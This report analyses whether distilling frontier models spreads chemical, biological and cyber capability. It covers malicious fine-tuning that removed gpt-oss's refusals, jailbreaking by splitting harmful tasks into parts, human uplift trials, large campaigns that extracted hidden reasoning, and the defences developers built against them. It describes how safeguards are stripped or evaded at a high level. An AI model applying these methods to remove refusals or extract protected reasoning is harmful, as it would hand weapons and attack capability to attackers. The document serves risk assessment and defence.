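The difference between the two students' scores measures what exact traces add to visible content, not the total uplift from the source model. Suppose, hypothetically, that the exact-trace student scores 50 and the other student scores 45. If a similar student trained without any of the source's outputs scores 20, visible content alone provides 25 points of uplift, and hiding the reasoning prevents only 5 more. If that third student instead scores 44, visible content provides only 1 point, and hiding the reasoning prevents 5 of the possible 6.

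The most informative control here would be a third student that goes through the same later training and practises on the same kinds of task, but with its own answers instead of the source's. The pretrained student's score would not be a good baseline, because a model that has only been pretrained can fail a test by not following the instructions, and because reinforcement learning improves a student even without help from the source.

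Controls like this can change how a result is interpreted. In the chemistry experiment, students trained on their own answers gained little or nothing, so the gain had to come from Claude. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), from the AI company CTGT, reports the reverse in finance, where a model trained on its own outputs reached the same score as one trained on the outputs of a more advanced model. CTGT has a commercial interest in cheap specialised models and finance is far from computer security, so the result is weak evidence about cyber skills. But it shows that a student can improve after distillation for reasons unrelated to how good the source is.

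### Does hidden reasoning slow the growth of the threat?

If a frontier model's extra skill lies mostly in its reasoning, hiding that reasoning could weaken the link between the source model's capability and how much the student model gains from training on its outputs. Source models would keep improving, but attackers would see less and less of what made them better. OpenAI's comparison can't test this directly because it varies the kind of data, not the source model.

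Suppose, again with invented numbers, that exact traces from an older source give an uplift of 10 points and exact traces from a newer one give 20. The table shows two ways hiding the reasoning might work.

| | Older source | Newer source | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact traces | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Visible content, if hiding always costs 3 points | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Visible content, if hiding costs 3 points, then 10 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

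In the middle row, hiding the reasoning weakens every attack somewhat but doesn't slow the growth, while in the last row it removes most of the growth. An experiment with only the older source would give the same result in both cases.

Cyber tasks may be closer to the middle row than mathematics is. A model can solve a mathematics problem almost entirely in its private reasoning, but to investigate a program it has to run commands and respond to the results. These interactions were part of the visible content in OpenAI's study. A better source model chooses better commands, so some of its improvement is visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Kaunismaa and colleagues also got their uplift in chemistry from finished answers. Hidden reasoning may therefore reduce the benefit of a better source model without removing it.

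The student's later training weakens the protection further. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers usually test defences immediately after distillation, as if attackers would stop training at that point. In the paper's experiments, some defences that had looked effective failed after reinforcement learning. After that training, data easily available from commercial models had improved a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. The paper concludes that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough for someone to reconstruct roughly how the model reasoned.

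This result, from a separate team, agrees with OpenAI's finding that the advantage of exact traces shrank. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning lets the student work out its own reasoning by trial and error. The source's data then only has to make the student good enough to succeed sometimes, because a student that always fails gets no reward to learn from. An approximate version of the reasoning may be enough for that.

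Reinforcement learning, however, needs a way to score the student model's attempts. A computer can check a mathematics answer or whether a program still has a flaw, but it can't check a chemical procedure. A judge model could score the procedure, but the student might learn to write answers that score well without being correct. So the evidence that later training makes up for hidden reasoning applies best to cybersecurity and mathematics. Hiding the reasoning could have a more lasting effect in chemistry and biology, although nobody seems to have measured it.

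O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that hiding the reasoning also harms legitimate users, who pay for it and need it to notice when an autonomous system is going wrong. He also describes the reinforcement learning in OpenAI's study as lightweight. If he is right, a more determined attacker could train the student for longer, and the study doesn't show how that would affect the remaining difference.

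### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years. Developers had often judged such releases by how reliably the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the version the developer releases, while an attacker can retrain it. They therefore fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

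They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Additional training brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero and left the model's general abilities mostly intact. They then used OpenAI's best internal reinforcement learning methods to improve the model at biology, with access to web browsing, and separately at cybersecurity.

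For comparison, they tested OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, for example, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless parts.

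| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before fine-tuning | Much better on many tests | Slightly better, within the margin of error |
| o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the other three | No better on any test |
| Open-weight models of the time | Generally the best, often by small margins | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better at long written answers, worse at finding mistakes in protocols | Not compared |

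The biology gains look larger than they are. On one test of long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while experts scored about 20%. The fine-tuned model beat the experts, but part of its gain over the released model came from no longer refusing. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. An attacker can get a similar benefit without frontier model outputs by using any capable open-weight model that will answer and can search the internet.

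SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and beat DeepSeek R1 with browsing by roughly three to five points. These comparisons probably overstate gpt-oss's advantage over other open-weight models, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, which contributed to its decision to do so.

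The team also looked for signs that missing knowledge limited gpt-oss's performance. OpenAI had filtered dangerous material out of the model's original training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities and no such reduction. That suggests an attacker wouldn't quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But Wallace and colleagues note that further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have raised its scores.

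### Training on a stronger model's successes

The cybersecurity tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. It also tested models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into in a sequence of steps. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges.

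The team also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions that a precursor of o3 had produced for some of the training challenges. This is distillation from a stronger model on the skill being tested, so it should be easier than an elicitation attack, but it produced no improvement. Having gpt-oss rephrase the solutions to better match its own writing didn't help either.

This is the clearest negative result so far for the idea that a stronger source makes a more dangerous student, but the experiment had little chance of showing an effect. The solutions came from the easier sets, and gpt-oss already did well on high-school challenges, so it may have had little to learn from the solutions. It had also undergone extensive reinforcement learning before release. By contrast, the student in the chemistry series, Llama 3.3 70B, was an older kind of model and further behind its best source.

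Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses in working independently, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Specialised cyber training didn't fix these. A newer frontier model might demonstrate better habits while doing ordinary programming work, but gpt-oss might not be able to learn them, since its extensive training in this kind of work had not been enough.

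An attacker can also get more from the same model by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a copy of published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

### An estimate for August 2025

Wallace and colleagues describe their study as an estimate of the worst case, but it shows only how far one team got. An attacker with better data or tools could get further. The estimate is still worth taking seriously, because few attackers have OpenAI's methods or a comparable budget, and building some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. But the team also lists reasons the estimate may be too low, including small training sets and simple tools for the model.

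The estimate also depends on the source models available at the time. o3 wrote part of the biology training data, and a precursor of o3 supplied the cyber solutions. By then, o3 was no longer OpenAI's most capable model for biology, because the company had been treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in that field since July.

Much stronger source models have come out since then, with especially fast gains in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI then began planning as if each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, Critical, meaning that with suitable tools it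 can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra's safeguards block harmful cyber work, but its answers to ordinary programming questions still come from a far stronger model than any source in the gpt-oss study.

It is uncertain how much this raises the worst case for gpt-oss. The chemistry series suggests that an unchanged student can gain a lot from a better source, but the failed cyber experiment suggests that gpt-oss might gain little. A new test with a 2026 source would help settle the question, and it would cost little compared with the original study if it used only supervised fine-tuning.

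The comparison with other open-weight models is also out of date. In summer 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting flaws in web browsers, compared with 24.4% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for leading American models with their safeguards disabled. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 never did.

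K3 did better on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts and averaged 17, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with either test. The simulation had no active defenders, and it differs from OpenAI's cyber ranges, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, in August 2025 neither o3 nor the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss could complete a single range without hints, and OpenAI rated four of the five as easy. An attacker in 2026 could probably get more cyber capability by downloading K3 than OpenAI managed to train into gpt-oss a year earlier.

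## Trials with people: from better answers to real capability

The chemistry experiment and OpenAI's tests scored what a model wrote or did on a computer. To make a chemical or biological weapon, a person also has to carry out the instructions with real equipment and notice when something has gone wrong. Better answers from a student model may make its user more dangerous, or the user may still fail as often as before. Few studies have tested this by measuring what people can do.

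These studies also report "uplift", but they compare against people without AI, usually with only the internet, rather than people using an untuned student model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers drop the phrase "human uplift study" and state the AI system, outcome, population and comparison. The most useful trial here, which nobody seems to have run, would compare people using a tuned student model with people using the same model before tuning.

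### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

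The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol, so they had to find a method and choose the materials themselves. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks.

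Four of the 77 people with models finished (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With numbers this small, the one-person difference means very little. If two more people in the model group had finished, it would have been ahead at 7.8%.

The models seem to have helped more with partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

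The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core tasks. So few people finished that, by the team's calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

### What the wide interval permits

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 100 out of 1,000 novices could do such a task with only the internet, about 142 could do it with both the internet and AI, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 262.

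The interval is therefore consistent with AI having made novices worse or having more than doubled the number who succeed, but a tripling is unlikely. Hong and colleagues put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, although other versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reasonably concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that AI probably had no large effect on completing all three core tasks.

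This result puts a rough ceiling on how much an elicitation attack with Llama 3.3 70B could have helped a novice in 2025. The participants could use Claude 4 Opus, the best source model in the chemistry series, and the student trained on its outputs still fell short of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average. If the frontier models did little for novices at the laboratory bench, a much weaker student would presumably have done less. The comparison is inexact because the trial was in biology rather than chemistry, and the ceiling doesn't apply to a student trained on the outputs of a 2026 model.

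### Missing hand skills or bad advice?

The small effect was surprising because the models did so well on written questions. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice or by watching others, such as keeping a sample sterile or seeing that cells look unhealthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, improving a model's written answers may hardly help.

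But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that wrong advice was also a large part of the problem. Their November 2026 reanalysis for SecureBio and RAND used the participants' chat records and laboratory notebooks. It focused on a task that began with choosing the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them, which people could do entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the model group requested the right materials but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed during the lab work.

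Many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who requested any materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. At that rate, there would have been about 25 successes if all 60 had made the right choices. This estimate is probably too high, because people who recognised the right choice may also have been better at the rest of the task.

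Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written prompts better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, though correct advice on one step doesn't guarantee that novices will finish the work.

The reanalysis is also relevant to the grading in the chemistry experiment. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly produced answers that looked plausible but were wrong. The chemistry judge missed about half of the planted mistakes, so a student model's score could rise while its user still failed at the same step.

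### Written plans and computer tasks

AI helps novices much more when the task is on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Even then, people don't get the full benefit of the model. The Hindustan Times reports that on a virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22% and novices using AI averaged 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without a human. Some of the difference may be because the novices used older models.

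Amazon's study of attack planning shows most directly that expert answers don't necessarily produce better results. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only public tools. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model.

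The quality of the model's instruction did not predict how much the plans improved. The experts rated 69% of its instruction in chemistry and 68% in the radiological domain as equivalent to an expert's or better, but only the radiological plans written with the model were materially better than those written without it.

To count as a material improvement, a gain had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise an existing plan. Nobody carried out the plans, so even the radiological result concerns only their quality on paper. Amazon trained the model further before release and reports that it then stayed below the thresholds.

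In cybersecurity, researchers can test a whole attack without physical danger. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 157 people, run for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Access to AI made little measurable difference to how many people completed a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the harder ones. On the easiest attack, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Most of the novices' benefit came at the beginning, as it did in the laboratory trial.

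Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. A fine-tuned model that doesn't refuse would spare an attacker this delay, so the trial may understate how much an equally capable open-weight model would help. The trial also measured only help to people, whereas a newer model can do much of the work itself, as Kimi K3 did in the simulated attack on a company network. In such tasks, a higher score for the model translates fairly directly into greater capability for whoever runs it.

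### Developers' judgments of 2026 models

No one seems to have published a randomized laboratory trial with a 2026 model. The main evidence on those models and weapons comes from system cards, in which developers report a model's abilities and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model does not reach "CB-2", which concerns new ones, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also thinks Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

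*CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential. This need not conflict with the laboratory trial, because Mythos 5 came out a year after the trial's models, and a developer can treat a model as having reached a level as a precaution, without showing that people succeed with it.

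The judgment about well-resourced attackers concerns a different population. A trained team already has the hands-on skills that novices lack and can recognise some of a model's mistakes. It may need help only with a few difficult decisions, where a better answer could matter a lot. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its weaker Sonnet 5. It thinks the model gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but is uncertain how much it might speed up people with expertise. A team with money and technical staff is also more likely to be able to carry out an elicitation attack, although it could then pass the fine-tuned student model on to novices.

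The two kinds of evidence also differ in independence. Hong and colleagues counted physical results using criteria they had set in advance. One of the trial's two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI developers, but neither funder had authority over the design. Anthropic is judging its own product, and it has commercial reasons to find the risk low enough for release and perhaps to make the model sound powerful. But it can test a model before release and without safeguards, which outsiders often can't. Its assessment is the better guide to 2026 models simply because the trial didn't include any, but it is still an informed opinion about what attackers could do rather than a count of what people did.

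Experts have also misjudged this kind of question before. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median forecast for the model group was 27%, more than five times the actual figure, and the median virologist predicted 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 16%. Despite knowing the subject well, the virologists evidently misjudged how well novices would do with AI.

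### How answer scores might relate to success

The table uses invented figures to show three ways a user's chance of completing a harmful task might change as successive fine-tuned student models score higher on written answers.

| Student's score | Flat | Gradual | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 45 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 60 | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| 75 | 5% | 20% | 40% |

If the relation between answer quality and real capability is flat, something other than advice is holding the user back, such as hand skills or access to materials. The rise in APGR from 38.8% to 71.1% would then show that the student model had improved, but it would be almost no evidence of greater danger. If the relation is gradual, each improvement in the source model adds some risk, and the uplift in points is a fair measure of how much. If there is a threshold, most improvements add no risk and one adds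 a great deal. Two students below the threshold, scoring 45 and 60, would look equally harmless in a trial, and fine-tuning would matter most for a student already close to the threshold.

When every step of a long procedure has to work, success depends on the advice reaching something close to a threshold of quality. Choosing DNA pieces in the laboratory trial was similar, since a slightly better wrong answer was of no use. Success at growing cells seems to improve more gradually with better advice. For skills that people learn better from a video, better advice from a model may make almost no difference. A whole project combines all of these, and the step that advice helps least limits how much better advice can achieve. If a user has a 30% chance of getting through one step whatever the model writes, perfect advice on everything else can't raise the overall chance above 30%.

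Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expect a gradual rise. After learning the trial's result, they predicted that 7% of a model group would finish a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may now be too low, because they predate the reanalysis that showed how much of the failure came from wrong advice.

Success in the laboratory also does not necessarily lead to harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would cause at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. The median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a new trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the forecasters' estimate of the risk.

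A trial at one date can't distinguish the three shapes, because it compares people with and without AI rather than people with models of different strength. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, but heavy use may mean that someone was stuck. A better design would give different groups an untuned student, a tuned student and a frontier model. If it counted only completed projects, each group would need about 430 people by the usual formula to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10%. That is more than five times the group size in the 2025 trial. Recording progress on each step would take fewer people and show where better answers help.

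## Distillation campaigns against deployed models

In the experiments on elicitation attacks, researchers chose the source model, the student model and the questions. Outside the laboratory, companies have been collecting frontier models' outputs on a far larger scale. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of what they had observed. Both have a commercial interest in the subject, but hardly anyone else can see the traffic to their models.

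### What the developers observed

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long, multi-step tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
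| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive answers |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges, so the total mostly reflects one company's activity. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their value. DeepSeek had under 1% of them, but in some it asked Claude to grade answers, and a developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. The student model then learns from Claude's judgments instead of copying its text, and a grade may be only a few words long.

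The listed targets don't include chemistry or biology, though DeepSeek's varied reasoning tasks may have included some. The companies concentrated on coding and tool use, which are easy to sell and are the harmless skills closest to those used in computer attacks. If commercial copying has accidentally made open-weight models more dangerous, the effect is most likely to appear in cybersecurity.

A copier can take advantage of a new release quickly. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently expected the newer source to be more useful, as newer sources were in the chemistry series. The new model may not have taught its student better, though, since in several studies of harmless distillation the stronger of two sources produced the worse student.

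CNAS cites Nathan Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the three campaigns, which implies 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Examples in the chemistry dataset averaged about 1,900 tokens. Long exchanges are plausible for coding, where a model reads files and runs commands, but the total is still the number of exchanges multiplied by an assumed length.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a July 2026 operation to extract protected reasoning. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, about four each. It later linked over 15,000 users to similar activity and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked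 to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate and did not name the models involved.

By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and according to Asianet Newsable the pace had risen significantly over the summer. The rise could reflect more campaigns, better detection or both. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how much data copiers collect, because a copier who loses an account may open another.

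Some of the traffic may not have been for training. Anthropic claims, according to Tom's Hardware, that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot may have wanted better answers for its customers, training data, or both. Anthropic also says that Moonshot recovered Claude's hidden reasoning, which customers would have little use for, so Moonshot probably wanted at least some of the data for training.

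### Attribution and denials

Anthropic says it attributed the three campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic did not publish the data.

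OpenAI is more cautious about who was behind the July campaign. It attributes a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot but doesn't know whether the other users belonged to the same operation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence even for its attribution of the core cluster.

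Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it was too soon at the time to know whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that the July campaign helped to train K3, but a large contribution is unlikely because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the surge in requests. The data could have gone into a later model, and K3 could have benefited from earlier campaigns. Moonshot could therefore have run the July campaign and still be right that K3 doesn't owe its abilities to distillation.

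### How much capability moved?

The developers' accounts are fairly good evidence of demand, of the skills copiers want and of how quickly copiers adapt, but they don't show how much the copiers' models improved. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before committing to new restrictions on AI models.

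CNAS thinks the existing evidence is enough to act on. It argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if the campaigns weren't helping them. It also cites remarks by Chinese researchers and engineers about the industry's reliance on distillation, and suggests that China's weak market for expert-written training data leaves its developers few alternatives.

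This makes it likely that the companies gain something, but the gain could be money or time. A developer that can get the same training data from Claude for a tenth of what it would cost to produce has reason to copy even if the finished model is no better. CNAS itself notes that distillation saves Chinese developers some of their limited computing power. They probably put some of what they save into making models better, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

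According to CNAS, measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the developer's starting model nor its private training data, and the distilled data is scattered across several American providers. Even with all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might also go out of date, because copiers keep finding new uses for a source model, such as cleaning data or grading answers.

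Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation contributed to their abilities. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on technical benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern if technical skills are easier to copy, but so could a decision to spend limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

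CNAS also cites limited measurements of publicly available distilled models by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which distillation meaningfully improved performance on specific benchmarks. Together with the controlled experiments, these measurements leave little doubt that the technique works. But results from models whose training is public can't show what share of another company's progress came from distillation.

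### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the most important disputed case because of its skill at computer attacks. The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released the open-weight model in August 2026. The table compares it with two of Anthropic's Mythos models. Z.ai's figures, which nobody had independently verified at the time, come from The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Anthropic's figures come from Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

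| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| Complete attacks in 410 attempts on ExploitBench | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. It roughly matched the earlier Mythos Preview, and the difference of six attempts in 410 could easily be chance. Anthropic has an interest in stressing the danger of a rival's open-weight model, and Z.ai has an interest in advertising its model's skill. However, The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government centre also assessed GLM-5.3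 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

The evidence about where this skill came from is much weaker. According to The Tribune, Anthropic says Z.ai extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a more cautious version of the claim, that Z.ai tried to distil capabilities from Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

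Z.ai says on its model page *GLM-5.3* that the model uses the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the stages after pre-training. The company told reporters that it had expanded reinforcement learning and used longer and more varied tasks. It says cyber skill developed faster than it expected. This doesn't contradict Anthropic, because fine-tuning on another model's outputs is also post-training. Z.ai's statement rules out a better base model as the explanation but leaves both distillation and reinforcement learning possible.

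GLM-5.2 is the closest available baseline for GLM-5.3 because the two share a base model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both failed on those tasks. So post-training made a real difference, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from American models' outputs.

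Suppose GLM-5.2 scores 25 on a cyber test and GLM-5.3 scores 55. If the same post-training without outputs from American models would have produced a score of 50, those outputs added 5 points; if it would have produced 30, they added 25. Only Z.ai could run that comparison exactly. GLM-5.2 can't serve as the baseline because Z.ai also changed the rest of the post-training, and GLM-5.2 may already have learned from American models.

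Outsiders could still run a useful partial test because GLM-5.2's weights are public. They could fine-tune one copy on a frontier model's harmless outputs from coding and defensive security tasks, then give that copy and an unmodified one the same reinforcement learning. The difference between the two would suggest how much distillation could have contributed, but not what Z.ai did. This test would cost far less than the full replication that CNAS describes.

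If Anthropic is right, either Z.ai got past the American models' cyber safeguards or the answers those safeguards permitted conveyed much of the skill. In the second case, GLM-5.3 would be a commercial-scale example of the elicitation attack that Kaunismaa and colleagues demonstrated in the laboratory. OpenAI's transfer study doesn't settle this, because it didn't measure what visible content adds by itself.

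### Defences and their results

OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed the US government to act against distillation, and Trump officials have threatened Chinese companies with sanctions. But Brockman told reporters in July that technology can also address the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported large improvements in their technical defences, which focus on protected reasoning.

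Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times, this figure reflects a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract. Anthropic restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses classifiers to block extraction attempts, and bans or limits persistent abusers.

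KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* cautions that Anthropic measured this 90 to 99% reduction in attacks itself, on its own platform, without an independent audit. Distillers may have moved to other providers. The figure probably also misses any extraction that Anthropic failed to detect, and copiers have an incentive to look for methods that avoid detection.

OpenAI measured its defences with simulated attacks, which avoids that problem, but the results depend on how good the simulated attackers are. The attackers tried to recover reasoning that the model had generated for an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Asianet Newsable reports that the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% for reasoning generated in the current request.

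The first result is a 270-fold reduction and the second is about 25-fold. An attacker who can choose between the two routes will take the easier one, so the most relevant comparison is between the old 54.0% and the new 0.9%, a 60-fold reduction. If attempts were independent, the average number needed per success would have risen from about two to about 110. That is a serious obstacle for someone who needs millions of traces, especially if failed attempts lead to account bans.

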